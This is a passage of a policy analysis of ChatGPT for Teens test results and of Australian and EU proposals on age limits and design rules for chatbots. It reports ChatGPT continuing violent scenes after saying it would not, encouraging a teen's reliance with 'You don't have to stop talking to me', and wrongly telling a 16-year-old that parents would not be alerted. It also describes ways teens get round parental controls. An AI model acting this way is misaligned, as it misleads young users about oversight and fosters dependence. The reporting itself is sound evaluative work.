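| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
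| Did at least one of these three things | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged telling a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The report's best-known figure is that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals. It made 74% of them and missed about 52 of 201, compared with about 46 misses before the launch. Chance could easily explain a difference of six. A reply that urged a girl to tell her mother counted as a miss if it named no hotline, professional or medical resource.

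More worryingly, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, as the institute acknowledges, so the teen version isn't necessarily the cause.

OpenAI told Fried that its own larger dataset showed hotline resources being displayed more often to users under 18 during the period. Fried's report gives no figures. The increase could have occurred because more teenagers raised these subjects, even if ChatGPT responded less reliably to each of them.

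The content of the replies was often good. ChatGPT generally didn't provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, which CCDH had obtained from an older model in 2025. In one conversation about an eating disorder, it refused to name a minimum number of calories and repeatedly told the girl to see a doctor. But after the launch, only 13% of replies to the 201 crisis prompts contained a question, down from nearly all before it. Those earlier questions often checked whether the teenager was in immediate danger.

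ChatGPT also refused every request for romantic or sexual role play, before and after the launch. It was less consistent when a tester began talking like a partner without asking for role play. For example, it answered "Are you cheating on me?" as the tester's partner. It also continued some violent scenes right after saying it wouldn't.

The new rules on emotional dependence had little visible effect. The testers used 168 prompts on subjects such as friendship and growing up, and most replies were much the same as before. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

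Some parental controls were easy to get around. A teenager could leave study mode during study hours by deleting a prefix from a message, and could avoid quiet hours by changing the device's time zone. OpenAI told Fried that the exit from study mode is intentional, and that it designed study hours to be flexible after consulting teenagers and education experts. That is defensible for homework if parents understand that they are setting a default that teenagers can change. The time zone workaround is harder to defend because quiet hours are supposed to block access.

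### "Unacceptable risk"

The institute gave ChatGPT its worst rating and called on OpenAI to turn off teenagers' access until independent tests confirm that the safety features work. The rating depends heavily on a strict standard that required ChatGPT, for each of five severe harms, to provide a resource in at least 95% of the cases that called for one. ChatGPT fell short on three of the harms: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and beliefs detached from reality.

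A strict standard is reasonable when one missed case could lead to a death. But the report doesn't test competing chatbots the same way, so it can't show whether teenagers who lost access to ChatGPT would end up using something safer.

Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it evaluates, as ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) points out. Nothing in the verdict suggests that the funding softened it. OpenAI reviewed a draft for factual errors but had no say in the findings.

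### Whether the parental alerts work

In a separate test of the alerts, the testers opened more than a dozen free accounts and linked each to a parent's account. They posed as four teenagers in crisis and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent's account received an alert.

The testers received four alerts on the accounts they had used for weeks. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. The other two came after the launch, on a different account, within an hour of testing on those subjects. The institute concluded that alerts depend more on a history of troubling conversations than on how serious any one conversation is.

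OpenAI also told the institute that alerts start working only about three hours after the accounts are linked, so much of the testing may have finished too early. After reviewing the report, the company updated its help page for parents to say that this can take "up to a few hours".

This objection is stronger than it may first appear, because a delay after linking would produce the same pattern: nothing on new accounts and some alerts on old ones. The institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alert, but it didn't publish how many. Suppose there were six. If the system sent an alert in 39% of such conversations, six accounts in a row would still produce none about 5% of the time:

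(1 − 0.39)⁶ ≈ 0.05

A test of six accounts therefore couldn't rule out an alert rate of up to about 39%. Even 39% would be poor for conversations this explicit. Repeating the test on accounts linked a day earlier would largely settle the dispute.

The four alerts on the older accounts don't provide a failure rate either. After the launch, one account sent 251 prompts that called for a crisis resource and produced only two alerts, but a parent doesn't need a separate alert for each prompt. A more important problem is that the alerts didn't give the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether the danger was an hour or a day old.

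More alerts wouldn't always be better. One of the invented teenagers lived with an abusive father, and alerting him to her state of mind could have put her in more danger. On another linked account, ChatGPT told a 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact parents, although alerts were switched on. It should at least tell teenagers accurately whether their parents might be alerted, so they can decide what to disclose.

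### What parents need to know first

Alerts and time limits work only for families that have linked their accounts. The parent has to know that the child uses the chatbot, set up an account, and send or accept an invitation. The teenager has to agree and stay linked. Before its test, the Youth AI Safety Institute wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

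Some families would drop out at the first step, given that 85% of the Australian parents knew about their child's use of an assistant but only 43% about use of a companion. Suppose that a quarter of the parents who know about a product go on to link an account:

Assistants: 0.85 × 25% = 21%

Companions: 0.43 × 25% = 11%

The quarter is only an illustration. Whatever the real share, if informed parents were equally willing to set up such controls, the controls would cover about half as many companion users as assistant users. Children using products designed to feel like a friend would therefore have the least coverage.

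Parents who know about ChatGPT may not know about every account their teenager has. A teenager can keep a linked account for homework and open a second one with an adult's birth date. The parent would then unknowingly depend on age prediction for the second account.

### Australia's rules for companions

Australia has put more of the burden on companies. Its Age-Restricted Material Codes have applied to AI services since 9 March 2026. Under the codes, companies that run companion chatbots must either prevent them from generating material unsuitable for children, such as sexually explicit content, or introduce appropriate age assurance. They must also provide crisis and mental health information. A company that ignores a direction to comply can face civil penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

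That month, eSafety published the four companion services' answers to its transparency notices. It had sent the notices in October 2025, so the answers describe what the services did before the codes applied. None of the four had a meaningful age check. They relied mainly on the age users gave at sign-up, or on app store ratings. Two of them, Nomi and Chub AI, had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation.

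| Service | What changed after the regulator's questions |
|---|---|
| Character.AI | Introduced age assurance in Australia in early 2026 and removed chat for under-18s |
| Chub AI | Withdrew from Australia |
| Chai | Ended free access to chats with companions and now requires a subscription |
| Nomi | Committed to further age assurance |

The regulator called these changes positive, but some are much more valuable than others. Character.AI is the only one of the four that both introduced age assurance and stopped offering minors its main feature, while Nomi had only promised changes. Requiring a subscription keeps out children who can't pay, but it doesn't establish anyone's age.

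It is also hard to tell what caused the changes. The companies were answering a regulator's questions as new rules approached, and Character.AI was facing public criticism and a lawsuit over a boy's death. The codes are better suited to explicit content than to manipulation. As the regulator describes them, they may not cover a chatbot that never mentions sex but tells a child it is jealous of her friends.

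### The privacy cost of stronger checks

Asking for a birth date collects almost no information, but it stops only children who answer truthfully. Age prediction catches some of the others, although it requires OpenAI to analyse how people use ChatGPT and what they talk about. An ID check is harder to fool, but people have to give a company a document or an image of their face.

OpenAI limits this last drawback by leaving the check to Persona, which deletes the ID or selfie within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. A breach could still expose the ID or selfie before it is deleted, and users have to trust both companies to do as they say. Adults who dislike having their behaviour analysed can stop the predictions by verifying with Persona, but they then have to hand over an ID or selfie. They can also email OpenAI to object.

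Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* notes that the appeals process falls back on traditional age verification with selfies. Adults whom the software mistakes for minors therefore bear the burden of proving their age, and a stricter setting would increase the number of adults affected.

The institute's recommendations would go much further. It wants OpenAI to keep known teenagers off ChatGPT for now and to treat everyone who isn't a verified adult as underage. Together, these measures would require hundreds of millions of adults to prove their age before using ChatGPT at all. Keeping unverified users in the teen version would be milder, since most adults could ask about a recipe or a spreadsheet without noticing the difference.

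How much privacy is worth giving up for an age check depends on what the check protects children from. A reliable check seems proportionate for a companion chatbot that produces explicit sexual content, and an adult who refuses it loses little. The case for a check is weaker for an assistant that people use for work and school.

Several of the most useful protections don't require an age check. Adults can be suicidal or lonely too, so OpenAI could have ChatGPT give any user in crisis a hotline, ask whether they are safe, and avoid encouraging any user to depend on it. OpenAI would then need to know a user's age mainly to alert parents and to keep children from seeing material that adults may choose to see.

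## EU proposals for age limits on chatbots

The European Parliament called for an age limit on AI companions in November 2025, and two advisers to the European Commission's president made a similar recommendation in July 2026. But the EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September, sets age limits only for social media and video-sharing platforms. It regulates how companies design ChatGPT and other chatbots but sets no minimum age for using them.

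### Parliament's limit of 16 for companions

Figueiredo and Brandstätter's *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* (September 2025) said standalone chatbots were in a "regulatory grey zone" under the DSA. On 26 November 2025, the European Parliament adopted a resolution calling for an EU-wide minimum age of 16 for social media, video-sharing platforms and AI companions. Children aged 13 to 15 could still use them with a parent's consent, according to Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*.

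Members supported the Commission's work on an age verification app, but insisted that age checks be accurate and protect children's privacy. They added that companies using such checks must still make their products safe. The resolution has no legal force. In its formal reply, the European Commission (2026) pointed to the cases it had opened under the DSA against TikTok, Instagram and Facebook, partly over addictive design.

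If "companion" means a product marketed as one, Parliament's age limit would not cover most of the conversations that worry people, because children have those conversations with assistants. A 14-year-old whose parents refused to let him use Character.AI could have much the same conversation with ChatGPT.

### The co-chairs' limit of 13

Ursula von der Leyen announced an expert panel on children and social media in her 2025 State of the Union address. The Special Panel met on 5 March, 16 April and 16 June 2026 to discuss the scientific evidence, existing laws and possible recommendations. Different specialists took part in each meeting, and the co-chairs, Fegert and Melchior, take sole responsibility for the recommendations in their July report.

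Those recommendations cover "social media+", the co-chairs' term for services that include social networks, video games, app stores and AI systems that pose risks to minors, such as AI companions. Fegert and Melchior want these services closed to children under 13 until the companies show that the services are safe by design. Member states could add limits for older teenagers.

It isn't clear whether this category would include ChatGPT. The co-chairs define it by risk, which could include AI assistants, but their examples of risky features, such as infinite scroll and autoplay, come from social media. If ChatGPT were included, the main effect would be to turn OpenAI's existing ban on children under 13 into law. Many children under 13 use AI assistants anyway, so a legal limit without better age checks would probably do little more than OpenAI's rule does now.

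Fegert and Melchior present the restriction as a precaution that companies can end by proving their services safe. That could take chatbot companies years. Hardly any researchers have tracked how chatbots affect minors over time, so no company could offer convincing proof today. Companies would also struggle to gather evidence about children who aren't allowed to use their products.

### What the KIDS Act allows at each age

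The legal scholar Stephan Dreyer observes that most news coverage of the Commission's proposal focused on the age limit of 15 (Dreyer, *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*). Under Article 6(1) of the draft, teenagers could open their own accounts on social networks and video-sharing platforms from that age. Dreyer considers the limit only a very small part of the draft, which has more than 40 articles and also contains a long list of design requirements and fairly specific rules on how companies must establish users' ages.

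The design requirements apply to social networks, video-sharing platforms, online games, app stores, AI companions and "general conversational chatbots", as Galissaire explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (2026). ChatGPT appears to fit the last category.

| Age | AI companions, under Parliament's resolution | Risky AI systems, under Fegert and Melchior's report | Social media and video sharing, under the KIDS Act | Chatbots, under the KIDS Act |
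|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | No access | No access until companies show they are safe | No account of their own | Design rules, no age limit |
| 13–14 | With a parent's consent | Member states may set limits | "Mini account" set up by a parent | Design rules, no age limit |
| 15 | With a parent's consent | Member states may set limits | Own account, with protections | Design rules, no age limit |
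| 16–17 | Allowed | Member states may set limits | Own account, with protections | Design rules, no age limit |

Parents have the largest role in the first two age groups. A child under 13 could watch certain video services designed for younger children, but only through a parent-controlled tool that the company must provide. At 13 and 14, children could use social media through a mini account that a parent creates and supervises. Services would have to limit the child's contacts and cap screen time at an hour a day, according to Smalley's *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (2026).

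None of this applies to a standalone chatbot. Under the KIDS Act, a 12-year-old who couldn't open a TikTok account could talk to ChatGPT for three hours a night, as could a 14-year-old who had used up the hour on a mini account. OpenAI's own rules would still exclude the 12-year-old.

Roeingh's *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (2026) describes a proposed rule for chatbots built into social networks, video platforms and games. These services could not activate a chatbot automatically for minors, display it prominently or encourage them to use it, and would have to make opting out easy. The rule would affect products such as Snapchat's My AI. Stanciuc's *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (2026) summarises the proposal as switching off AI chatbots for minors, which is easily misread as a ban.

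### Rules on dependence and memory

Article 14 of the draft contains the main rules for chatbots that minors can use. Companies would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would have to assess risks before releasing a chatbot and monitor them afterwards. By default, a chatbot could not use what a minor had told it in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it.

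The rule on dependence addresses a problem that tests of single replies can't detect. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed the child and promises to always be there. Each message seems harmless, but after months the child may rely on the companion instead of people.

It will be hard to tell when a company has broken this rule. The draft doesn't ban emotional engagement, and comforting a lonely teenager is part of what makes a chatbot useful. It is easy to judge a chatbot that produces hurt-sounding messages when a child leaves, but much harder to judge one that is patient and kind every evening, because it may become important to a child without saying anything manipulative. The same design may also affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Roeingh adds that a model can learn to be agreeable during training, which Article 14 doesn't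 expressly address. A company would presumably still be responsible for how the finished product behaves.

The restriction on memory is easier to check. OpenAI would have to make a change wherever saved memories are on by default for teenagers. The Commission argues that memory lets a chatbot accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns, which is plausible but untested in the surveys. One drawback is that a pupil working on a three-week history project would have to explain it again in each new chat.

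The safety exception matters because a chatbot without access to a child's earlier suicidal message may misinterpret a later message. To use the exception, though, a company must keep the earlier conversation and decide whether it indicates danger. The rule would therefore limit what a chatbot mentions to a child more than what the company stores.

Small companies would not have to monitor their chatbots after release. This is a considerable gap because dependence takes time to develop and some companion services have had no dedicated safety staff.

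### Who would have to prove their age

The design rules would apply to every user unless the company has established that the person is over 18. OpenAI, by contrast, currently treats users who say they are adults as adults unless its software flags them as possible minors.

Under the KIDS Act, a child who lied about her age would still have the protections until she passed an age check. Adults would also have them until they passed one, so a 40-year-old who wanted ChatGPT to remember past conversations might first have to prove that he is over 18.

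How well an age limit works depends on which methods of checking age are allowed. The draft specifies when companies must verify age and when they may use other methods, such as estimating it. If estimation is enough for chatbots, OpenAI could rely on its existing software, which mistakes some minors for adults. Verification would stop more minors but would require adults to prove their age.

The Commission hopes to make verification less intrusive with an EU app that confirms a person's age without sharing unnecessary personal data. Member states were due to introduce it "soon", according to the European Commission's *Protecting children online*, last updated in June 2026. AK Europa's *Protecting minors online special panel issues recommendations*, a response from Austria's Chamber of Labour, calls for a "double-blind" system, in which the service confirming the age would not know which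 website the person was visiting and the website would not know who the person was. This would address much of the privacy objection to ID checks, though people without the app would need another method.

### Two laws for one conversation

Article 14 of the KIDS Act would apply to ChatGPT whether or not it searches the web. Lawyers disagree about whether the DSA covers conversations without a search, such as the one in which the Dublin boy talked about feeling worthless. Article 14 also has no threshold of 45 million users, so it would cover companion apps that are too small to be designated under the DSA.

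The DSA's advantage is flexibility, because OpenAI has to look for risks to minors that lawmakers may not have foreseen and then choose suitable measures. The drawback is that OpenAI makes the first judgement about both the risks and the remedies. An age limit leaves a company less room for interpretation, since a regulator can check whether 12-year-olds have accounts without having to show that the accounts harm them. But it also denies children under the limit homework help and harmless conversations. Article 14 falls between the two, because it names the design problem but leaves companies to judge what is likely to cause dependence.

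Galissaire explains that under the KIDS Act, the DSA's supervisors would oversee social networks, games platforms and app stores, while the AI Act's supervisors, including the Commission's AI Office where relevant, would oversee chatbots. One conversation with ChatGPT could therefore concern the Commission and Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán under the DSA, and the AI Act's authorities under the KIDS Act. The draft calls on them to coordinate. Stanciuc reports fines of up to 6%, as under the DSA, but it is less certain that this ceiling would apply to chatbots, because they would have separate supervisors.

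The Act is still a proposal. Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments meet, must both approve it and can change it, so an age limit for companions could return. By early December 2026 neither had approved it, and the public comment period announced in the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act* was still open. OpenAI's duties under the DSA will begin well before any of these rules could apply.

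### Arguments for and against limits

Fegert and Melchior argue that age limits can change what society considers normal. They compare age limits to the bans on corporal punishment in Germany and Sweden, where attitudes took more than a generation to shift. A common limit may also help parents, because it is easier to refuse a child an Instagram account if none of her classmates has one.

That second argument is weaker for chatbots. A social network is worth joining because friends are on it, while ChatGPT is just as useful to a child whose friends don't use it. A child barred from ChatGPT would lose its help, but not a place to meet friends.

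Fegert and Melchior also cite a survey in which 92% of Europeans said that protecting children online should be a priority for the EU. This shows support for EU action, but not for any particular age limit.

Children's rights organisations generally want companies to change their products, regardless of age limits. On 8 September, more than 140 organisations and experts wrote to von der Leyen about the panel's report. Their letter, the 5Rights Foundation's *Joint statement on the ‘Child safety online’ report* (2026), calls for "a safer digital environment for children". In October Eurochild, a network of children's rights organisations, welcomed the KIDS Act as a necessary step. The best reason for their emphasis on design is that a safer chatbot would still protect children who have passed the age limit, such as 16-year-olds, whom none of the EU-wide limits would keep out.

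In its *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (7 December 2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, supports covering companion and general chatbots in one framework and asks for the protections to be independently verified. Asking for independent verification is reasonable, because a company that earns money from frequent use has a motive to conclude that its chatbot doesn't cause dependence.

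Digital rights groups are more critical. EDRi, a network of European digital rights organisations, argues in *How can the EU protect children online while dismantling the very rules* that children's rights depend on how digital systems are governed. It objects that the EU is turning to restrictions while weakening the laws that address those systems. This argument is strong against an age limit that replaces other duties, but weaker against the chatbot rules in the KIDS Act, which add duties and set no age limit. Von der Leyen had said in May that an age limit would not remove platforms' responsibilities, according to The Brussels Times' *Von der Leyen signals sweeping restrictions to shield children from online harms* (2026).

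Jan Penfrat, a digital policy specialist, criticised the KIDS Act for a different reason the day before its official release. Penfrat (2026) expected it to have "devastating effects" on the Fediverse, a group of linked social networks run by many separate operators, and on the distribution of open-source apps. Age checks are a heavier burden for a volunteer with one server than for OpenAI. The objection concerns social media much more than chatbots, but lawmakers would have to address it in the same law.

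Businesses' concerns are mostly about scope and cost. In Euronews' *The EU KIDS Act* (2026), the lawyer Peter Caddock warns that companies whose services aren't aimed at children could face new duties. Euronews' *Could the EU Kids Act unwittingly widen the transatlantic AI divide?* (2026) raises the possibility that Europe will fall further behind the United States. Caddock's point is correct for chatbots, but it is a weak objection because children use general assistants far more than products made for them.

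*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), written for American lawmakers by the US think tank ITIF, opposes age checks for all users and bans for all minors. Roughly nine in ten ChatGPT users are adults, so a universal check would mostly inconvenience people it isn't meant to protect. ITIF prefers measures such as parental controls, a system for flagging child users, and rules for conversations in which children express suicidal thoughts. Such rules could help without requiring anyone to show ID, but parental controls have often failed to reach the families that need them.

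### Countries that want a higher age

Some governments may find the Commission's limit too low. According to Fegert and Melchior's report, France and Greece were planning limits of 15, and Sweden was planning one based on the year a child turns 15. Denmark was considering 16, with a lower age possible if parents agree.

The case for letting EU countries set their own age limits is that schools, digital skills and attitudes to parenting differ between them. Schaefer's *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban* (2026) notes that the co-chairs left room for stricter national limits. The European Commission instead chose a single age for the whole EU. Its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* argues that this will give companies legal certainty and all children a similar level of protection.

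Dreyer points out that the KIDS Act would apply directly in every EU country, with little room to deviate from it. EU law might then no longer allow a government to keep children under 16 off AI companions, even though the EU itself had set no age limit for companions.

### What Australia's experience shows

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large social networks to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. The rule does not cover standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT, so it can provide only indirect evidence of how an age limit for them would work.

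Fegert and Melchior write that early results from countries with blanket bans show most minors getting around them. Some minors, however, have left the restricted services and have more time for sport and for seeing people in person. Both observations are preliminary, since the co-chairs reported only seven months after Australia's limit began. The observations don't show that such limits are useless or that they work as intended.

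A limit that most children evade can still reduce harm, provided it doesn't make things much worse for those who evade it. Suppose that 60 of every 100 children get around a limit and the other 40 stop using the service. If all had faced the same risk, total harm would rise only if the risk to each of the 60 grew by more than two-thirds:

40 ÷ 60 = 67%

The children who get around a limit may well be the ones most attached to the service. If those 60 had suffered 80% of the harm before the limit, a 25% increase in the harm to them would cancel the benefit (20 ÷ 80).

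Such an increase is a real possibility with chatbots. A 14-year-old who claims to be an adult to use ChatGPT loses the teen version's limits on role play, and her parents lose the alerts. She may also be less willing to tell an adult about a disturbing reply if she wasn't supposed to be using the chatbot. Nobody has measured how much these effects add to the risk. Under the KIDS Act's default, lying about her age would not remove the protections unless she also passed the check.

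Limits on accounts would also be easier to evade on some chatbots than on social networks. A child needs an account to post on Instagram or message a friend there, but can use ChatGPT without one. An effective limit would have to cover use without an account too.

Another concern is that children who lose access to social media will turn to chatbots for company. The eSafety Commissioner began its survey less than eight weeks after the Australian limit took effect but had no matching earlier survey, so the results can't show whether anyone had switched. Repeating the survey could at least show whether chatbot use has since grown faster among 13- to 15-year-olds, who are subject to the limit, than among 16- and 17-year-olds, who are not.
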